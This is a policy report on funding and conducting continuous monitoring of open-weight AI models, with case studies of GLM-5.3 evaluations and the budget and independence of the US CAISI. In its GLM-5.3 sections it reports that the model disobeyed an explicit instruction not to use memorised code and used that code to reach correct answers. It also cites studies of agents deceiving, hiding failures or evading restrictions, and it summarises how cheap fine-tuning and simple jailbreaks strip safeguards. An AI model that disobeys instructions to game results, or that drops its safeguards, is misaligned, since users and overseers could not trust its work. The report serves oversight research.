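# Who could be paid to monitor open-weight AI models continuously

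## What monitoring open models involves

An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and modify. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's performance, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI all publish open-weight models, usually on model hubs such as Hugging Face, ModelScope or Civitai, which are websites that host models for download.

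Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it directly, small companies adapt it, and users run it without sending private data to anyone. It also means that no single party sees what happens to the model afterward. Continuous monitoring is meant to make up for that through repeated, funded observation of new releases, the versions people make from them, and how people use both. A single test or study does not count as monitoring. Who could be paid to do this work is unsettled, but the candidates include government AI institutes in the US and UK, the EU's AI Office, model-hosting hubs, the developers who release the models, insurers, and philanthropically funded observatories.

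### What the developer loses at download

When a developer keeps a model closed, the weights stay on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that the provider can then watch usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse and cut off abusers. It can also update the safeguards that are supposed to stop the model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, and it can retire the model as a last resort. The provider loses all of these powers over any copy of the weights that somebody downloads.

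Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why nobody can monitor open models centrally. Their group includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face, both candidates for paid monitoring work. Controls on closed models depend on every request passing through the provider's servers, which lets the provider check who its customers are and scan requests for signs of misuse. A downloaded model has no such central point. The developer may ship a filter to block harmful requests, but the user can leave it off. Open models also tend to pass through many people and organizations, often in several countries. Any of them can introduce harmful behavior, and after a few steps it becomes hard to say who should answer for the result.

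Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it released the model as open weights, which users were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can make a model harder to get by no longer distributing it, but existing copies keep working.

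Governments face the same limit. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use its models Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could not have done this if it had published the weights.

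People very often use downloaded weights to make new models, called derivatives, by further training, merging, compressing or repackaging them. Further training on a small set of examples, known as fine-tuning, can teach a model a language or a trade. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Compression usually means quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Someone else may then repackage the result as an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and act over many steps, and upload it for others to build on.

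Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 in computing costs. Developers have tried to build models that resist this. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defenses that outside testers have checked withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and even thousands of steps may take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars.

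Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model reveals little about its derivatives. They also argue that nobody should publish the weights of the most capable models, but their conclusion about testing holds whether or not one accepts that policy. It applies most strongly to tests of safeguards. Tests of what the original model can do are a rather better guide to its derivatives, since removing a model's refusals leaves its knowledge in place.

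### Three layers of work

Monitoring open models involves testing major releases, tracking derivatives on model hubs, and detecting real-world use and misuse. Each needs different data and runs at a different speed.

**Testing major releases.** Testers download a new model, measure its abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and try to get past its safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did this with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. NIST (2026) published the results on July 17. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of comparable US models. But GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals)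 better than other Chinese open models CAISI had evaluated.

CAISI cautioned that the jailbreak results cover only attacks through prompts, and that anyone running the model on their own hardware can get around the safeguards anyway. This caveat applies to every test of this kind. A more telling test is to fine-tune the model as a bad actor would and then measure what it will do. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025 and found such tests for only one, gpt-oss.

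The timing of this work depends on when developers release new models. CAISI examined four leading Chinese models that came out between spring and late summer of 2026, and the results quickly become outdated. GLM-5.2 was the open-weight model most capable at hacking as of June, but CAISI soon found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, outperformed it.

A finding made after a model's release can lead to a public warning. For example, NIST announced that CAISI had compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and cautioned that the DeepSeek models' security shortcomings and censored answers might put application developers, consumers and national security at risk. A government can also use a finding to change what it buys or how it regulates the next release, but it cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

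To track derivatives, the monitor watches the hubs rather than the developers. For each upload, it tries to determine the source model, what the maker changed, and whether the safeguards still work. Hubs already host millions of models, and potentially thousands more arrive every day, so the work has to be daily and mostly automatic.

Uploaders don't always disclose where a model came from, so researchers have developed ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights, including statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. One comparison takes little compute, but checking one day's 3,000 new uploads against 1,000 known originals would take 3 million comparisons. Casper and colleagues judge that tracing ancestry across the whole ecosystem is not yet feasible. Current methods mostly assume a single parent, so they fail on merged models. They also work poorly on distillation,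 in which a developer trains a new model on an old one's output. Tracing a model is even harder when someone deliberately hides its origin. Watermarks, which are identifying signals that a developer plants in a model, can vanish after ordinary fine-tuning or quantization.

The natural response to a harmful derivative of an open model is to take it down. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, but they note that hubs such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break the hubs' rules. A takedown helps somewhat by making a model less convenient to get, but it removes the model from only one website and doesn't affect private copies or copies on other hosts.

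**Detecting use and misuse.** The evidence for this layer is outside the AI industry, in police files, hotline reports, criminal marketplaces, and the experience of organizations that run the models. Casper and colleagues report, based partly on evidence from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Establishing this required looking at what offenders were using, because testing the original models at release would not have shown it.

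Monitoring open models requires a permanent channel for incident reports, since incidents can happen at any time, and periodic field studies of how people use the models when nothing has gone wrong. Neither is well developed. CAISI held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after deployment, and the resulting NIST report (2026) records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. CAISI described the field as fragmented. The workshops covered deployed AI in general, where a provider often has usage logs. When someone runs an open model on a private machine, there are no logs to request, and outputs such as fraudulent emails aren't labeled with the model that wrote them.

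Misuse findings can lead to the widest range of responses, including a warning to likely victims, a criminal investigation, or a request that a model hub remove a particular derivative. They may also support policy changes unrelated to the weights, such as better email filters or tighter control of a dangerous material.

### The 2024 plan for a government monitor

The US government once had a fairly detailed proposal for doing much of this itself. It came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. In a July 30, 2024 report that President Biden's executive order on AI had called for, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them.

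NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compared three courses: restricting the publication of weights, evaluating open models continuously while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose continuous evaluation because it judged that the evidence justified neither imposing restrictions nor ruling them out permanently. Monitoring would allow time to hire people and learn. NTIA expected it to require significant public investment and to impose costs on companies that would have to supply information. It also warned that a badly run program could waste money without reducing risk much.

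The plan in NTIA's *Recommendations* was to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act. To collect evidence, the government would keep a portfolio of specific risks, each with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses prepared in advance. NTIA wanted some indicators to give early warning by tracking closed models, which usually reach a new capability first. It called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway." *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's November 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts that runway at only about half a year for hacking skills.

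Lead time matters because NTIA thought restrictions could work best only before a capability appears in an open model, since the capability may be impossible to remove afterwards. NTIA also acknowledged that without better research and monitoring, evidence of danger might emerge only after the dangerous models had been released.

NTIA cautioned against relying on a model's size to set thresholds. Biden's order had defined the models of concern partly as those with tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell below that threshold but beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

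NTIA's *Appendix* illustrates a monitoring template with the risk that AI increases the number of people able to build a weapon. Experts would test leading open and closed models. They would score how much expertise a person still needs with a model's help, from a specialized doctorate down to that of an average adult, and how easily that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. Each pair of scores corresponds to a cell in a grid that lists options. If building the weapon would still take a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the recommended option is to do nothing. If an average adult could build it with supplies from a local shop, the responsible agency would choose among restricting the models, restricting the materials, and controlling how customers fine-tune closed models. In an intermediate case, where it would take a master's degree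 and materials from a specialty supplier that sells without legal restrictions, the options are to restrict the models or the materials.

NTIA offered the grid to illustrate a method, which is useful because it requires officials to decide in advance how they would respond to bad news. But the grid is a template for testing major releases and has no step for finding derivatives, even though the would-be weapon maker may use a stripped-down derivative. NTIA also left the question of legal authority largely to others.

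The larger obstacle was practical. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks from open-weight models or deal with them well, and much of the plan was about building that capacity.

Only part of NTIA's monitoring plan survived. NTIA had looked to the US AI Safety Institute, at NIST, to test leading models. In June 2025, under the Trump administration, the Commerce Secretary re-established the institute as CAISI, and the testing continued. A month later the administration published an AI Action Plan with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, as the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* describes. The government now promotes open models while testing some of them. But NIST's list of the center's work, which includes evaluations, guidelines and research agreements, has nothing resembling the plan's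 portfolio of risks with thresholds and prepared responses.

### Why nobody is eager to pay

Monitoring open models is short of money because it is a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of those. Suppose a monitor discovers that a popular derivative of an open model is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks. The monitor's warning helps every hospital, including those that contributed nothing, so each hospital does best by letting others pay. The monitor also cannot charge for the warning without withholding it from people who need it.

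Casper and colleagues make a similar point about research, calling the science of managing open-model risks a collective good and observing that private actors have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards. Monitoring is probably harder to fund because it is a recurring expense. A developer that pays for it may also get bad publicity about a model it can no longer fix.

Governments exist partly to pay for services like monitoring, as they do for weather forecasts and disease surveillance. But models cross borders, so a warning funded by American taxpayers also protects people in Brazil, and every government has some reason to wait for another to pay. A company with enough of its own money at risk might still pay for monitoring in its line of business, but it would then have a reason to keep the findings to itself.

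### Four tests for a monitor

Four tests help to judge any institution that might take the work on.

- **Incentive:** does it gain or lose by finding and reporting a problem? A company that earns money from a model's popularity loses.
- **Capacity:** does it have the staff, computing power, data access and stable money? Testing a few major releases a year takes much less of this than scanning a hub every day.
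- **Independence:** can a funder, government or developer suppress or steer its findings?
- **Legal authority:** can it compel information, order a correction or have a model taken down?

CAISI does well on incentive but fails on independence. It neither sells nor hosts models, so it loses no customers over a damning result. But at the end of June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. In August, Representative Khanna (2026) demanded an explanation for reports that the White House had ousted two of the center's leaders and that CAISI could not publish its assessments. By November, the government had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*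 (2026).

NIST posted the GLM-5.2 assessment in July and one of its successor, GLM-5.3, after that model's release in August, so the same story slightly overstates things when it says the center has stopped publishing its research. Still, if the White House can decide which results the public sees, the center fails the test even when it publishes everything. ABC News reports that some people see an advantage in the new arrangement, because closeness to the president might bring the center more than its current $10 million a year. More money would improve the center's capacity but wouldn't make it more independent.

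## GLM-5.3: who examined one open model after its release

At least five outside organizations, including CAISI, published tests of GLM-5.3 within eleven weeks of its release. They had no standing arrangement for dividing the work, so the model is a good example of who monitors an open model when nobody is assigned to do it.

### When the weights came out

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. At first it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That puts the release at about August 28, so the day counts below, which start from that date, may be off by a few days.

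GLM-5.3 received some real scrutiny during the two weeks, but Z.ai chose who took part. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. In their trials, they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. These findings help the software's maintainers, but they are also a fair indication of what an attacker could do with the same model.

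Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded model.

### Five examiners in eleven weeks

CAISI was the first to publish an examination of GLM-5.3. Twelve days later Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, published *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a study by its own staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By October 23 Epoch AI had ranked the model on an index of cyber ability, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarize in *The Epoch Brief*.

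Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, examined GLM-5.3 next. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) and Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) cover its report. Neither mentions a client or funder. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its results a day after the first press reports on Irregular's work. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports them. Epoch then ran another test, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*.

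Most of these tests concern exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack.

| Date and days after release | Examiner and funder | What it tested | Main result | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 17 (20) | CAISI, US government | Cyber ability | Most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks to date, about four months behind leading US systems | AsiaOne |
| September 29 (32) | Anthropic, own money | Building exploits; strength of safeguards | Working exploits in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Claude Mythos Preview; weak safeguards | AsiaOne; Fasano and colleagues |
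| By October 23 (56) | Epoch AI, own nonprofit budget | Position on an index of cyber tests | Level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier | Mantell and Stewart |
| By October 29 (62) | Irregular, funder not reported | 13 multistage attacks on simulated networks; obedience to instructions | Completed three attacks at least once and refused none; broke rules in separate tests | Pogorelec |
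| October 30 (63) | Japan's AI Safety Institute, Japanese government | Exploits for 41 known flaws | Average score of 8.34 out of 16 | 日本時事新聞 |
| By November 11 (75) | Epoch AI, own nonprofit budget | Exploits for recent Firefox versions | Working exploits for six versions, at about $1,000 each | Bogaart and colleagues |

Twenty days is fast for a government body, although anyone could download the model throughout that time. The Japanese institute was further behind. On October 2 it reported that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread to open models only to a limited extent, but it had tested GLM-5.2, and the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for about five weeks when the report came out.

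The institute then tested GLM-5.3, but its first run badly understated the model's ability. Its benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model submits code to a grading tool, which runs it and awards up to 16 points based on what the code achieves. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points on the first run, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had averaged 2.80. The score was low because the model never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, according to the logs. The institute changed three settings that control the model's reasoning mode and whether it gets its own earlier reasoning back. GLM-5.3's average then rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 under the same settings.

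GLM-5.3 reached the benchmark's highest level on eight tasks, meaning it could run code of its choosing or control which instruction the program executed next. GLM-5.2 never reached that level, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached it once. The institute reran only the two Chinese models with the new settings, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus.

The institute cautioned that it had tested V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser, and that the flaws were public, so the answers may have been in the model's training data, 日本時事新聞 reports. Irregular's results make the second concern more serious. In separate tests, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, Pogorelec reports.

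Epoch's November test partly addresses both objections. The model targeted Firefox, working backward from patches that had not yet reached users, which makes memorized answers less likely. However, a patch shows where the flaw is, so the test provides little evidence about the model's ability to find unknown flaws.

The Japanese institute also proposed using such results to help security teams decide which flaws to fix first. These teams always have more flaws than time to fix them, so they rank them by severity and by evidence of real attacks. The institute suggests also considering whether an open model has been able to exploit the flaw in a test. It has not yet checked whether this improves the ranking. Still, such a warning can be useful after release, when the model cannot be recalled.

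### Level with Mythos, or half a year behind

Published assessments of GLM-5.3 seem to conflict. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic rated it close to the older Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. CAISI placed it about four months behind the leading US systems, and Epoch placed it six to seven months behind.

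Much of the difference comes from what each examiner compared the model with, and when. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026. An open model that matched it in late August would have been more than four months behind, and closed models have improved since. Anthropic's verdict is therefore consistent with CAISI's.

GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview scores 165, and the best closed models by late October scored 171. Epoch counted back from October to get its lag of six to seven months. Counting back from late August instead gives four or five months, which is close to CAISI's figure. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar range of four to seven months, though for the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

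Epoch's and Anthropic's results still differ somewhat on how close GLM-5.3 is to Mythos Preview. On Epoch's scale, GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview, and closed frontier models took about six months to gain the next six points. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the two models were almost level in Anthropic's test, where GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be luck.

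The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different things. Anthropic tested one skill, whereas Epoch's index combines several tests. Axios reports that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. A model can match the leaders at a skill its developer has worked on and still trail them elsewhere. Consistent with this, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the two sets of scenarios were not identical. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some index scores rest on only a few tests.

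Test settings also affect scores. On ExploitBench, CAISI got about 9.8 points out of 16 by letting the model try each task three times and keeping the best result, while the Japanese institute allowed one try. Z.ai reported about 8.7 and says on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that it ran the test inside Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool.

The comparison with Mythos Preview is probably more useful to someone defending a hospital network, because it describes what an attacker can now download. An official who wants to know how much warning closed models give needs the lag in months.

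### A competitor as monitor

There is a good case for letting rivals monitor each other's models. Anthropic has people who know how to build exploits, plenty of computing power, and its own restricted model to compare against. It also has a reason to look hard, because finding weak safeguards would hurt Z.ai and, if anything, help Anthropic.

Public weights also let others check a competitor's claims. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, and the Japanese institute and Epoch later found that the model could build working exploits. Such checks can be cheap. The Japanese institute estimated $679.28 in usage fees for all 41 tasks and logged about 74 hours of running time, not counting staff.

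One objection to Anthropic doing this work is that it sells closed models, which compete with open ones that customers can run cheaply and modify. Evidence that open models are dangerous supports restrictions that would hurt those competitors. This commercial interest doesn't make Anthropic's numbers wrong, but it could more easily affect what the company tests, what it uses for comparison and whether it publishes.

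Fasano and colleagues report that, in simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards at rates from 64% to 100%, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. But a company that keeps its model on its own servers can add protections that no downloadable model can keep. The comparison is therefore a fair way to judge which release gives attackers more help, but a poor guide to which company trained its model better to refuse.

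Fasano and colleagues also say that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. But if Anthropic's staff had found that the model was mediocre at hacking and refused most harmful requests, the company might not have published the result, because it would have had little commercial reason to. A monitor that reports only bad news is much less useful, because outsiders can't tell whether its silence means good news, no test, or a lack of interest.

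A competitor can also stop whenever it likes, and it can't make Z.ai answer questions or change anything. Its findings are still useful, especially with raw counts that others can check. They would be more useful if it committed in advance to which models it would test and when it would publish, whatever the results, and if a body with no products to sell reran a sample of the tests.

### What the examiners left out

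All five organizations concentrated on hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered safeguards and sensitive biology questions, but CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 dealt with cyber capabilities, so it doesn't show whether the newer model is more or less likely to help with dangerous biology. Anthropic did report a finding on safeguards, but it concerned cyberattacks rather than biology.

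Irregular's tests went furthest beyond hacking ability. In one set, it explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did and used the code to reach correct answers. This matters to companies that have no interest in hacking but want to give the model access to their systems. AsiaOne notes that Reuters had counted at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. Those cover Chinese models in general and aren't a check on GLM-5.3.

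Derivatives of the model received even less coverage. Irregular used the officially released weights. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) reports that Anthropic also tested Flash, Z.ai's own lighter version of the model, which built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. It adds that versions with the protections removed were already circulating online by the end of September. Le Fil IA publishes machine-written summaries that no person reads first, so its account is a lead to follow up rather than firm evidence.

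None of the five appears to have published measurements of any of those stripped versions. Most of these versions probably hack about as well as the original. A version that somebody has trained further on attacks would be more worrying, and testing the original weights cannot show how well it hacks.

No one seems to have repeated a test, either. A repeat could give a different result even though the model file never changes. The Japanese institute raised the model's score more than thirteenfold just by correcting its test setup. Attackers can also change the tools and information they give a model, and people get better at using a model after its release. The institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove the ability is absent. Epoch tested the model a second time in November, but it used a different test, so its two results don't show whether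 anything changed over time.

Little is known about what people did with GLM-5.3. Blanco, citing Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reports that by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October" followed later that month. On October 30, Lambert (2026) reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describing the wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialize.

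Nobody can easily tell which model wrote an exploit, so the quiet month and the disclosures reveal little about GLM-5.3 in particular. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on cloud machines they had hijacked. Evidence like that comes from people who investigate break-ins.

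## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI was the first outside examiner to publish results on GLM-5.3, and the Trump administration has already assigned it work that includes continuous monitoring. It opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025 and turned its work toward national security risks and foreign AI. ABC News reported in November 2026 that it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most writing about it still uses CAISI.

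The center's assignment comes mainly from the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, sorted the plan's tasks for the center into four groups: bringing AI experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, continuously monitoring AI while running those evaluations, and sharing the findings with industry and other countries. The plan says what agencies "should" do but doesn't legally bind them, as IFP notes, so an administration that lost interest in monitoring could stop it.

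Before the summer of 2026, CAISI's main public work on open models was a pair of DeepSeek evaluations. It published the first, a comparison of DeepSeek and American models, on September 30, 2025, and the second, on the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026. Sen. Budd's office cites the first for the security vulnerabilities it exposed and the second for showing how a leading Chinese model compares with American ones. Both help a company decide whether to adopt a particular model, but they came seven months apart and covered different models, so they were closer to one-off studies than to monitoring. CAISI then published more often, releasing results on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between mid-July and mid-September 2026. That is about as often as anyone could expect from a small team testing major releases.

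### How much money CAISI has

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because they count different things. For fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for the center, with no minimum, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. IFP arrives at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI received for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The appropriation has not grown, since the center also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

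President Trump asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2027, an increase of about $16 million. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, some $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, and to promoting AI that protects free speech and American values. The request also included 34 new AI positions. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented at a June meeting, gave the total as $28 million, apparently because it counted NIST's entire $17 million increase for AI as CAISI's. Nearly $1 million of that increase is a routine adjustment.

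Congress has not settled on a figure for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1. The government is running on stopgap funding that expires on December 11, according to the University of Washington. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its version of the spending bill in mid-November. The best current figure is the $10 million a year that ABC News reported that month. Since the loan covered only 2025 and 2026, CAISI may now have less to spend than it did last year.

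The House would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million in 2026 to $725.4 million, according to Gates and Szakal. IFP suggests that NIST could move existing money to CAISI if Congress doesn't add any, but the cut would make that harder.

IFP estimates that a limited version of the center would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The limited version could run basic evaluations and give officials a clearer view of the main risks, while the fully equipped one could carry out everything in the Action Plan. Trump's request would therefore pay for roughly the limited version. IFP based its estimates on conversations with people at leading evaluation organizations and on staffing at comparable institutions. The estimates are informed judgments from a group that wants CAISI to grow, but others have reached similar numbers. Representative Jay Obernolte,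 the California Republican behind the main CAISI bill, told the July hearing that the center would need closer to $100 million.

| Annual amount | What it would pay for or includes | Status in early December 2026 | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's own appropriation | Ceiling for fiscal year 2026 | Federal Budget IQ |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half of the loan | Available in fiscal year 2026 | IFP |
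| $20 million | Limit in Obernolte's bill | Approved by a House committee in June | FedScoop |
| $26 million | Limited center | Estimate | IFP |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal year 2027 | Congress undecided | House Science Committee |
| $84 million | Fully equipped center | Estimate | IFP |

### What $13.7 million of monitoring buys

IFP's budget for the equipped center includes $13.7 million a year to monitor AI continuously and run evaluations. Most of this is for staff. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical specialist, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplies this by 1.8, based on the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries, to get a total cost of about $350,000 per specialist. At that rate, $13.7 million would pay for about 39 specialists. CAISI's whole $10 million appropriation would pay for fewer than 30, with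 nothing left for computing power.

The $13.7 million also leaves out some of what those specialists would need, because IFP budgets separately for computing, outside contracts, managers and support staff. These shared costs make up most of the difference between the $52 million for IFP's four main lines of work and the $84 million. With a proportional share of that difference, monitoring would cost about $22 million a year, more than twice the center's current appropriation.

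Open models would get only part of this, because IFP wants the government to assess all models regularly, whether open or closed, American or foreign. If half of the specialists worked on open models, that would be about 20 people and $7 million in staff costs. IFP expects them not only to run benchmarks but also to experiment with scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, because a poor setup can hide what a model can do. They would also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed because the question was flawed. The Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3 was badly misleading, which shows why this work is worth paying for.

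If equipped, the center would also work with intelligence agencies to learn how people use AI abroad, and help set up an AI information-sharing center. Banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure would report AI-enabled attacks to this second center, which would alert the others so they could fix the same weakness. This would be a real start on detecting misuse, but it would depend on victims noticing that AI was involved.

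IFP's description of the monitoring line doesn't include scanning model hubs for derivatives, so even the $84 million center would need more money or a partner to do that work every day.

IFP also seems optimistic about how long tests will last. It expects most of the early technical work to go into building tests that could then run for many years before needing major updates, freeing staff for other work. Cybersecurity tests may become outdated much sooner. GLM-5.2 could not reach the top level of ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3, released about two months later, could. A few more improvements of that size would leave the benchmark with little to measure, so CAISI would probably have to keep paying for new tests as well as for people to run them.

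Funding alone wouldn't solve the hiring problem. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He favored recruiting them for temporary tours of duty. That could work for building a benchmark, but monitoring needs people who remember how last year's test was set up and can run it again.

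The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, has been acting director since then.

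IFP also suggests that other federal agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI, although it considers this a stopgap. For example, an agency worried about Chinese models in its own systems could pay for regular tests of them. Congress could also create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropies could support the center's work. IFP would use this money for talent programs and partnerships, and says that CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. If AI companies paid for the monitoring itself, CAISI would depend on the businesses whose models it was judging.

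### What CAISI can publish

The dispute over CAISI's publications began in June 2026. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Sen. Budd's office, the order's testing provisions direct the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring advanced models' cyber capabilities. Their agencies will decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model," and the NSA's director will decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd's office doesn't name CAISI among the agencies running this process.

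A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the center. Transformer writes that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments that month. In May, the Commerce Department had already removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on June 26. He supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that public findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The administration had made a similar case in its budget request, which included money for publishing evaluations.

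CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after Budd's letter, followed by a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3 with UK AISI and then the GLM-5.3 results. Either the order to stop never covered Chinese open models, or the White House soon made an exception for them. These evaluations were narrower than before. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation had covered censored answers, but the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) says that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models by August.

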